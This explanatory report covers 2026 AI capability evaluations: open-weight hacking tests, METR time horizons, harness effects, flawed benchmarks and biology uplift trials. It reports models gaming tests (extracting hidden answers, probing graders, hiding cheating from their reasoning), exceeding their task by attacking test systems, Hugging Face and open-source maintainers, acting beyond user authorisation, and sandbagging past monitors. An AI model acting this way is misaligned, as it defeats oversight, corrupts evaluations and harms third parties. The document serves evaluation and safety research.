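TechInformed points out that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 is therefore less than half the work, and K3 is further behind the American average of 28.5 than the step counts alone indicate. K3 does better against older models. Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over five months before K3, averaged 16 steps on the same range and never finished.

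An attacker with a 10% success rate may be able to keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, seven attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%), and 22 would give 90%. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6, so at similar prices 22 attempts would cost between $1,000 and $1,900. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated range, which has no defenders for a failed attempt to alert and has a route built in for the attacker. The 10% rate is also uncertain because it comes from one success in ten attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be 1% or 40%.

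The agencies therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it access. UK AISI limited its conclusion about Mythos in the same way.

### Did the agencies get the best out of K3?

The agencies call the assessment preliminary. They could run only a selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted. They also calculated an overall hacking score for each model, using a method based on item response theory. K3's score is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' scores cover more kinds of hacking, so K3's score has a wider margin of error.

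The set-up may also have understated K3's abilities. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the agent software doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning at each turn, and the agencies don't describe how their software handled this. K3 also uses many tokens, and each attempt on the range stopped at 100 million. AISI's own research has found that fixed token budgets can understate what agents can do. In an earlier study of open-weight models, the institute acknowledged that it had probably underestimated them slightly because it made no special effort to tune its set-up to them.

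A model's set-up affects some scores more than others. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own agent program and 67.3 with a minimal one, so it doesn't always need special software. ExploitBench results are more sensitive. When Lee and Brumley added prompts that urged models on during a run, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8 rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to eight and Kimi K2.6's rose from none to three. The prompts didn't help any model run its own code, but GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when OpenAI's own software replaced the standard software. A better set-up might well have raised K3's 32%, but it probably wouldn't have closed a gap of 20 tasks at the top.

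Weak elicitation would exaggerate K3's gap with the American models, but it couldn't have produced the completed simulated attack. A better set-up could only add to the evidence that K3 can carry out such an attack.

### Why a strong general model was weak at hacking

The Decoder suggests distillation as the cause of K3's weaker hacking skill. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn from many examples of programming and office work but few of attacks. It could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without acquiring its hacking skill. The agencies tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, so the tests showed abilities that someone distilling those models could hardly have reached.

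The mechanism is plausible, but the K3 results are weak evidence for it. A company that had distilled nothing and hadn't trained its model on hacking would get the same pattern. Fable 5 had also been open to the public for less than three weeks in total when K3 came out, which limits how much K3 could have gained from it. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it, and Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some AI experts doubt the White House's claim.

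K3's results in mathematics are also evidence against filters being the main cause of its weakness in hacking, though filters may explain part of it. According to scaling01, early results from Epoch AI put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath's difficult problems, which Anthropic has no reason to block.

Distilled models do not always do badly at security work. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) cites GLM 5.1's hacking skill as an example. But GLM 5.1 did poorly on ExploitBench, so its skill does not extend to every kind of hacking.

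Targeted training is a better-supported explanation. Z.ai let its next model, GLM-5.3, practise security tasks in controlled environments. In August it reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These are the developer's own figures, and if Z.ai tested the public versions of the American models, their filters may have lowered their scores. Epoch AI's Barry, however, estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. Still, the improvement suggests that a Chinese developer can make a model much better at hacking by training it to hack.

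K3 may also be less uneven than the headlines implied. scaling01 estimated its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which placed it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. thezvi thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice and guesses that it is six months behind. Its average on the simulated network was just above that of Opus 4.6, which also corresponds to a lag of about five months. Much of the contrast in July was therefore between the tests on which K3 did especially well and nearly everything else. K3 was unusually weak at exploiting browser flaws, but the frontier five months earlier predated Mythos, when no public model could exploit them reliably.

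### Rank and threshold

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, took the assessment as evidence that the United States still leads. The evaluators instead noted that completions of The Last Ones "are no longer exclusive to a small set of models". Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven out of ten attempts.

Both conclusions follow from the same data. Lutnick's is about how K3 ranks against other models, while the evaluators' is about whether it reaches an absolute threshold, which doesn't depend on how other models perform. If every American model had doubled its score, K3 would have fallen further behind but posed the same danger to a poorly defended company.

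Suppose a rival's capability always trails the frontier's by the same number of months. If the frontier reaches a dangerous level in April, the rival will reach it that many months later without ever taking the lead. A government that watches only the ranking would miss this, because the ranking would stay the same.

The Last Ones shows how short the delay L can be. Moonshot announced K3 exactly 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range. K3 was much less reliable than Mythos, so the delay would be longer if the threshold were six completions in ten attempts. Officials who use a threshold have to decide how often a model must succeed to meet it, and neither agency has set a figure.

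Semafor's column argues that a model that is neither better nor cheaper than its American rivals poses little risk to business or national security. This is reasonable for business, where customers compare products, but not for crime, because an attacker doesn't need the best model available. Semafor acknowledges that hackers could find open models valuable once someone removes the guardrails, but doubts that current Chinese models can do much damage.

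Attackers also can't use the American models as the agencies tested them, because the public versions have their filters switched on. Those versions may give less help than the scores suggest. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or network attacks, even though Moonshot had not yet published the weights. K3 could therefore be more useful to a criminal than the American models, despite its lower score.

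### What a lag means when the weights are public

When the government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic could switch it off for everyone within hours and bring it back with stronger filters. Moonshot gave up that option when it released K3's weights, and it can't enforce safeguards, monitor requests or ban accounts on copies that others run. Its licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but those terms would do little to stop someone already planning a crime.

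The lag is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI matched open models with the earlier closed models that performed most like them. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind closed models on the short tasks and did worse on The Last Ones. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls on them because it lacks hacking skill or because it fails to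 stay on track in a long task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly found that the model often started a long attack well but couldn't finish it.

The estimate comes from models that don't match Mythos, and UK AISI warns that it can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump. Counting four to seven months from Mythos Preview would give a date between August and November 2026, but K3's ExploitBench results show that an open model can pass one of Mythos's milestones while remaining far from another. AISI had planned to test K3 in the same way once the weights were out, but by 25 November its blog still listed only the preliminary assessment.

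K3's weights are public, but Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. That is beyond most individuals, though a well-funded group could rent them. Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw or block them. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used such models to fight off OpenAI's agents in July, the same month the agencies were testing K3.

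The preparation time helps only if people use it to fix software, and it can be shorter than the lag if they learn of the capability late. A developer can lengthen it by holding back the weights. The agencies published their findings four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's weights, and Moonshot later released them. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability and at first gave access only to selected security partners.

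## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: how test conditions change a score

A better set-up might have raised Kimi K3's hacking score by some points. Test conditions changed the results far more for two OpenAI models tested in 2026. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got results ranging from 11 hours to more than 270 hours on the same scale, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on a puzzle test, depending on the harness. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities that same month, for reasons largely unrelated to the puzzle test.

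### Measuring a model in human hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the scale METR uses and UK AISI has since applied to hacking. METR usually reports it at a 50% success rate, while UK AISI uses 80%. When the paper came out, frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

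METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes a geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. It runs the model six times on each task and checks for success automatically. It then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, like the one behind CAISI's capability scores. The curve gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

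p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which p is 50%, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80%.

METR's late-2025 curve for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Between those two points, the time a human needs doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. A 16-hour task is another 1.7 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, which lowers the odds to about 1:2, or a success rate of 33%.

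The 33% on 16-hour tasks only illustrates the fitted curve, and METR did not measure it. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, so its later estimates differ somewhat. Newer models have also gone well past Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview.

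A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's human times are those of a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and its tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, both of which most office work lacks. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore couldn't necessarily take over a 12-hour stretch of someone's job.

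### Three horizons for one model

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it.

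METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

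Each rule gives a poor measure of Sol's capability, for a different reason. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is, because it may have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it never did. A model probably cheats more often on tasks it finds hard, so discarding these attempts leaves a biased sample. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed.

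The choice also decides Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos, and 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR's usual rule is the best of the three for ranking models, because a user who asks for working software gets nothing from a model that has only found a way to pass the tests. The rule is less suitable for estimating danger, because it gives a score of zero for finding what a tester has hidden, an ability that is useful to an intruder.

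METR had to judge Sol partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded from these that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and that Sol would not allow AI research to run without people. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on the comparisons with rivals that the test was meant to improve on. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and warns the public against treating the exercise as formal oversight.

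### Why a few long tasks decide the result

The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. At six runs per task, that makes 30 runs on tasks that long.

Suppose a model's success rate fell with task length as gradually as Opus 4.5's did in the example above. If it solved 45% of 16-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 11 hours, and if it solved 55%, about 23 hours. That difference is three runs out of 30. At 80%, the horizon would be about 171 hours, but METR had almost no tasks that long, so the figure would be an extrapolation. METR fits its curve to all the tasks, and the shorter ones make it slightly more stable, but they can't show where a strong model begins to fail.

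The 30 runs also provide less information than 30 separate tasks would, because a model tends to get the same result each time it attempts a task. GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Cheating made Sol's result more uncertain, but METR's estimates were already imprecise. Its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails to set an upper limit on its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest. From May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

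METR has since changed its tests. In September METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November it published a wider update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

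The models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding long tasks should help METR see where strong models fail. People have to mark open-ended tasks and may disagree, but these tasks resemble real research much more closely than tasks a program can check.

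### How often models cheat

Sol is not unusual in cheating at all. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating on its hacking tasks attempted it at least some of the time, without any prompt to do so. The institute used a second AI model to read the record of each run and flag actions outside the task's rules. The Decoder gives the rates:

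| Model | Runs with a detected cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Sol comes second here, although METR had found it the worst of the public models it tested. The two results are compatible. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about three points either way, and the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be chance. METR adds that task wording and harness prompts can change how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on test conditions as much as a capability score does.

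UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training details matter more. Mythos Preview was the best model at hacking that AISI had tested that spring, yet it has the lowest rate of attempted cheating in the table.

AISI also can't rely on the models to report what they did. When asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often took the forbidden action without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an unsolvable task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

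People check the transcripts before AISI publishes any capability result, and the institute believes no model has gained a score by cheating without being detected. The checks take time and become less reliable if models get better at hiding what they do.

### Astra and the missing memory

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to explore and work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, scores a model by how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results from two harnesses on games the foundation doesn't publish.

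The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra could use the memory features OpenAI had built for it, which kept its private reasoning from one action to the next and replaced long conversations with summaries (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
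|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored higher at no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Its best result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July, after Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output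 tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW printed the comparison too. TNW's later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points rather than 92, so two-fifths of the apparent improvement came from the software around the model. The remaining lead is still very large, and it's fair to call Astra a much better player.

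ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing rivals because it gives every company's model the same interface. I think this is right, though, as with CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, identical conditions can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of a model that usually writes everything down. An official who cites the ranking should say that it compares models under a shared set of limits.

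A government that wants to know the worst a model could do needs results from the software that makes the model most effective, because that is what an attacker will use. Whether the comparison is fair to rival models doesn't matter for this purpose. Even a score from the provider's own harness is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since somebody else may build a better harness.

Other harnesses can change the ranking too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source agent kit, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, up from 30.16% on the Standard one. The company is reporting on its own product, and ARC Prize has not confirmed the result. If the claim is correct, the 32-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the Standard harness disappears when both models have good software.

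ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world tasks, and they contain nothing dangerous. A model that learns unfamiliar systems quickly might well become a better hacker, but an official would need a hacking test to find out.

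### When the tasks themselves are broken

Faults in the benchmark can also make a score wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs that CAISI later used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, just over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

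The 59.4% applies only to the problems that OpenAI examined. Broken problems are likely to be concentrated among those that models fail, so the rate in the rest of the benchmark is probably much lower. The audit still found about 82 broken problems in a set of 500, or 16%. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every broken one would score about 84%. GPT-5.5 scored 81% in CAISI's test and V4 Pro scored 74%, so their scores may have been close partly because neither model had much room to score higher.

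Contamination can change how models rank on a benchmark with broken problems. If the broken problems affected every model equally, they would lower all the scores and narrow the gaps but leave the order the same. Suppose one model solves 95% of the sound problems and another solves 90%. If both fail all the broken ones, they score about 79% and 75%. If the weaker model has seen the benchmark in training and remembers what the faulty tests accept for half of the broken problems, it scores 83% and takes the lead.

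FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. That figure covers the whole benchmark, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%. The hardest tier of the corrected version has 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points, and a single wrong answer key there could reverse the order of two close rivals. Scores from before the correction are also hard to compare with scores from after it.

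A broken test can mislead a safety decision by hiding an ability, as errors in the NSA's classified benchmark can. An official who sees a model stop at 80% may think it has reached its limit when the remaining problems are impossible to pass.

### Why OpenAI called Astra critical

On 7 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached it. "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Astra was the first model the company placed there. A model reaches the level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria:

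1. It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
2. It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Neither criterion mentions a rival or a rank.

Benchmarks were part of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of known browser flaws on which Kimi K3 had scored 32%. OpenAI did not trust the result because the test might be contaminated, so it built an internal version with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. On this set, Astra took full control far more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

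Those two flaws are better evidence than the perfect score because nobody had found them before, so Astra couldn't have been remembering an answer it had seen. It found them in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, during separate assessments led by security experts, and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI names neither product, and outsiders can't check how much the experts contributed. The criterion also requires success against "many" systems, so the company had to judge whether a few examples were enough. It had commercial reasons to avoid the label, which brought delays and limits on access, though the label also advertises how strong the model is.

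An outside test supports OpenAI's claim of a large advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten long scenarios. The two models' scores were much closer on shorter exercises, partly because Sol was already near the maximum score. Astra scored 52% at avoiding detection, about the same as Sol. The overall average doesn't show this lack of improvement, which matters in an attack on a company with an alert security team.

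Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, encrypted its saved versions and monitored its work inside the company. At release, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had measured those abilities with the same access as the testers, so the scores are much higher than an ordinary user would have achieved with the model.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

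A capability test is meant to find the best a model can do. A model's propensity is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm and a forbidden shortcut is available. One working attack is enough to show a capability, but a tester has to watch many runs to estimate a propensity, and the estimate may not hold in a new situation.

OpenAI presented Astra as an improvement on Sol in this respect. It built tests with "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task, and modelled the tests on the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sol, without its production safeguards, went for the honeypots in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

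Later that month, UK AISI reported results from simulations with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, had criticised OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting independent findings on Astra's behaviour that were in the system card.

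Both sets of results can be accurate. OpenAI applied the lessons of the Hugging Face incident when it prepared Astra, then tested the model on situations that resembled the incident. Good behaviour in those tests may not extend to different opportunities to misbehave. A clean record also doesn't rule out occasional misbehaviour, since a model that misbehaved in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing a hundred runs without misbehaving. On 9 September OpenAI revised the system card to state that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

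Capability probably explains some of the difference between Astra and Sol in AISI's test. A better hacker with the same inclination would complete more attacks, so the results don't show that Astra is four or five times as inclined to misbehave as Sol. Completed attacks matter more to their victims than the model's inclination does. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI's models. In October, AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during an incident at the institute.

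A model's behaviour can also distort the capability scores that officials use. Sol's cheating could have raised its time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270. A model can also lower its scores by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without being caught by the company's monitors when instructed to do so. Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. Still, it makes a low score from a model of this kind less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

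When METR tested Sol, it found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and would probably notice worse. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to hide them. Astra did better than Sol on OpenAI's behaviour tests and was harder to monitor. These results could mean that Astra really is better behaved or that it has learned to hide its bad tendencies. Finding out which is true requires access to OpenAI's internal systems that a pre-release test doesn't provide.

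In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do in internal tests. A higher score on a capability index would have made that fault a stronger reason to hold the model back.

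## Biology: high test scores and trials of what people can do with a model

OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as critical partly because the model had produced working attacks. Biology has no equivalent test, since nobody can safely let volunteers try to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Developers and governments have instead relied heavily on written questions about laboratory work. In 2025 models answered these questions well enough that Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards. The largest public trial of whether models help beginners in a real laboratory then found no clear benefit.

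### How exam scores led to precautions

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts.

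The strict marking helps explain the experts' low scores, but it applied to o3 as well, so it can't explain the model's lead. A better objection is that the exam covers only part of a virologist's job. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of this kind cover factual knowledge and short on-screen tasks but leave out the manual skill that experiments require.

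In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter filters on requests about weapons of mass destruction and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had reserved this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not established that it could. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution, and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

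Neither company claimed that high scores proved the danger. A model that fails a well-run exam on laboratory problems probably can't coach a beginner through them, so developers could easily rule out the danger when scores were low. They could no longer rule it out this way once models outscored experts. Adding filters was then a reasonable precaution, because going without them could contribute to a catastrophe and unnecessary ones mostly just inconvenience researchers.

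Anthropic has since divided the danger into two levels. CB-1 covers the help a model gives people with basic technical training to make known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers the help it gives groups with expert members to make novel weapons, which could do far more damage. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, since a model might save an expert team a lot of time without enabling it to make novel weapons.

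### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. In the summer of 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together imitate the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that researchers routinely work with and that isn't known to cause disease.

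The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They had to work out a method from a stated goal and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

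Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar exams, so the trial came close to directly testing whether high-scoring models help people in practice. The models ran without their safety filters, so the filters can't explain a weak result.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). People with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner on average. Even that gap in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

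The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons largely count the same people. It does suggest that the models helped people get started.

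### Why the trial leaves the question open

Far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and subject experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine people finished in total, so one more or one fewer in either group would noticeably change the comparison.

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models having cut a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it was, or having raised it more than two and a half times. The forecasters' prediction implied a ratio of 2.25, which is also inside the interval.

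Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect (its statistical power) if models double the odds of success, and about a 73% chance if they triple them. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%.

The researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that having a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This estimate is more informative than the comparison of finishers because it uses many more successes. However, the researchers designed the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

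For the core sequence, the same analysis gives a ratio of about 1.3, which would raise the number of finishers among 1,000 novices from 66 to about 87. Whether 21 more finishers matter depends on how many people try and on the other steps between capability and harm. The results are evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but they are compatible with no benefit or with a doubling.

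The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though much of the work depends on judging how something looks. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong answers, which an expert might have noticed. People with models asked for materials sooner on that task but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

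Newer models could have a larger effect. GPT-5 became available to the participants only partway through the trial, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people will get better at using models and developers will build better tools around them. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and didn't have participants combine the steps into one project.

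### Studies that found larger effects

Other studies have found much larger benefits. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that novices with models were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. It also reported that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Anthropic's evidence for activating ASL-3 included a trial in which people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet at planning how to acquire a biological weapon.

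| Study | Who did the work | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Models and experts, separately | Answer questions | o3 44%, experts 22% |
| Anthropic's 2025 trial | People with or without Opus 4 | Write a plan | About 2.5 times the score with the model |
| UK AISI's 2025 study | Novices with or without models | Write a protocol | Almost 5 times as likely to succeed with a model |
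| Hong and colleagues | Novices with or without models | Carry out laboratory tasks | About 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with wide uncertainty |

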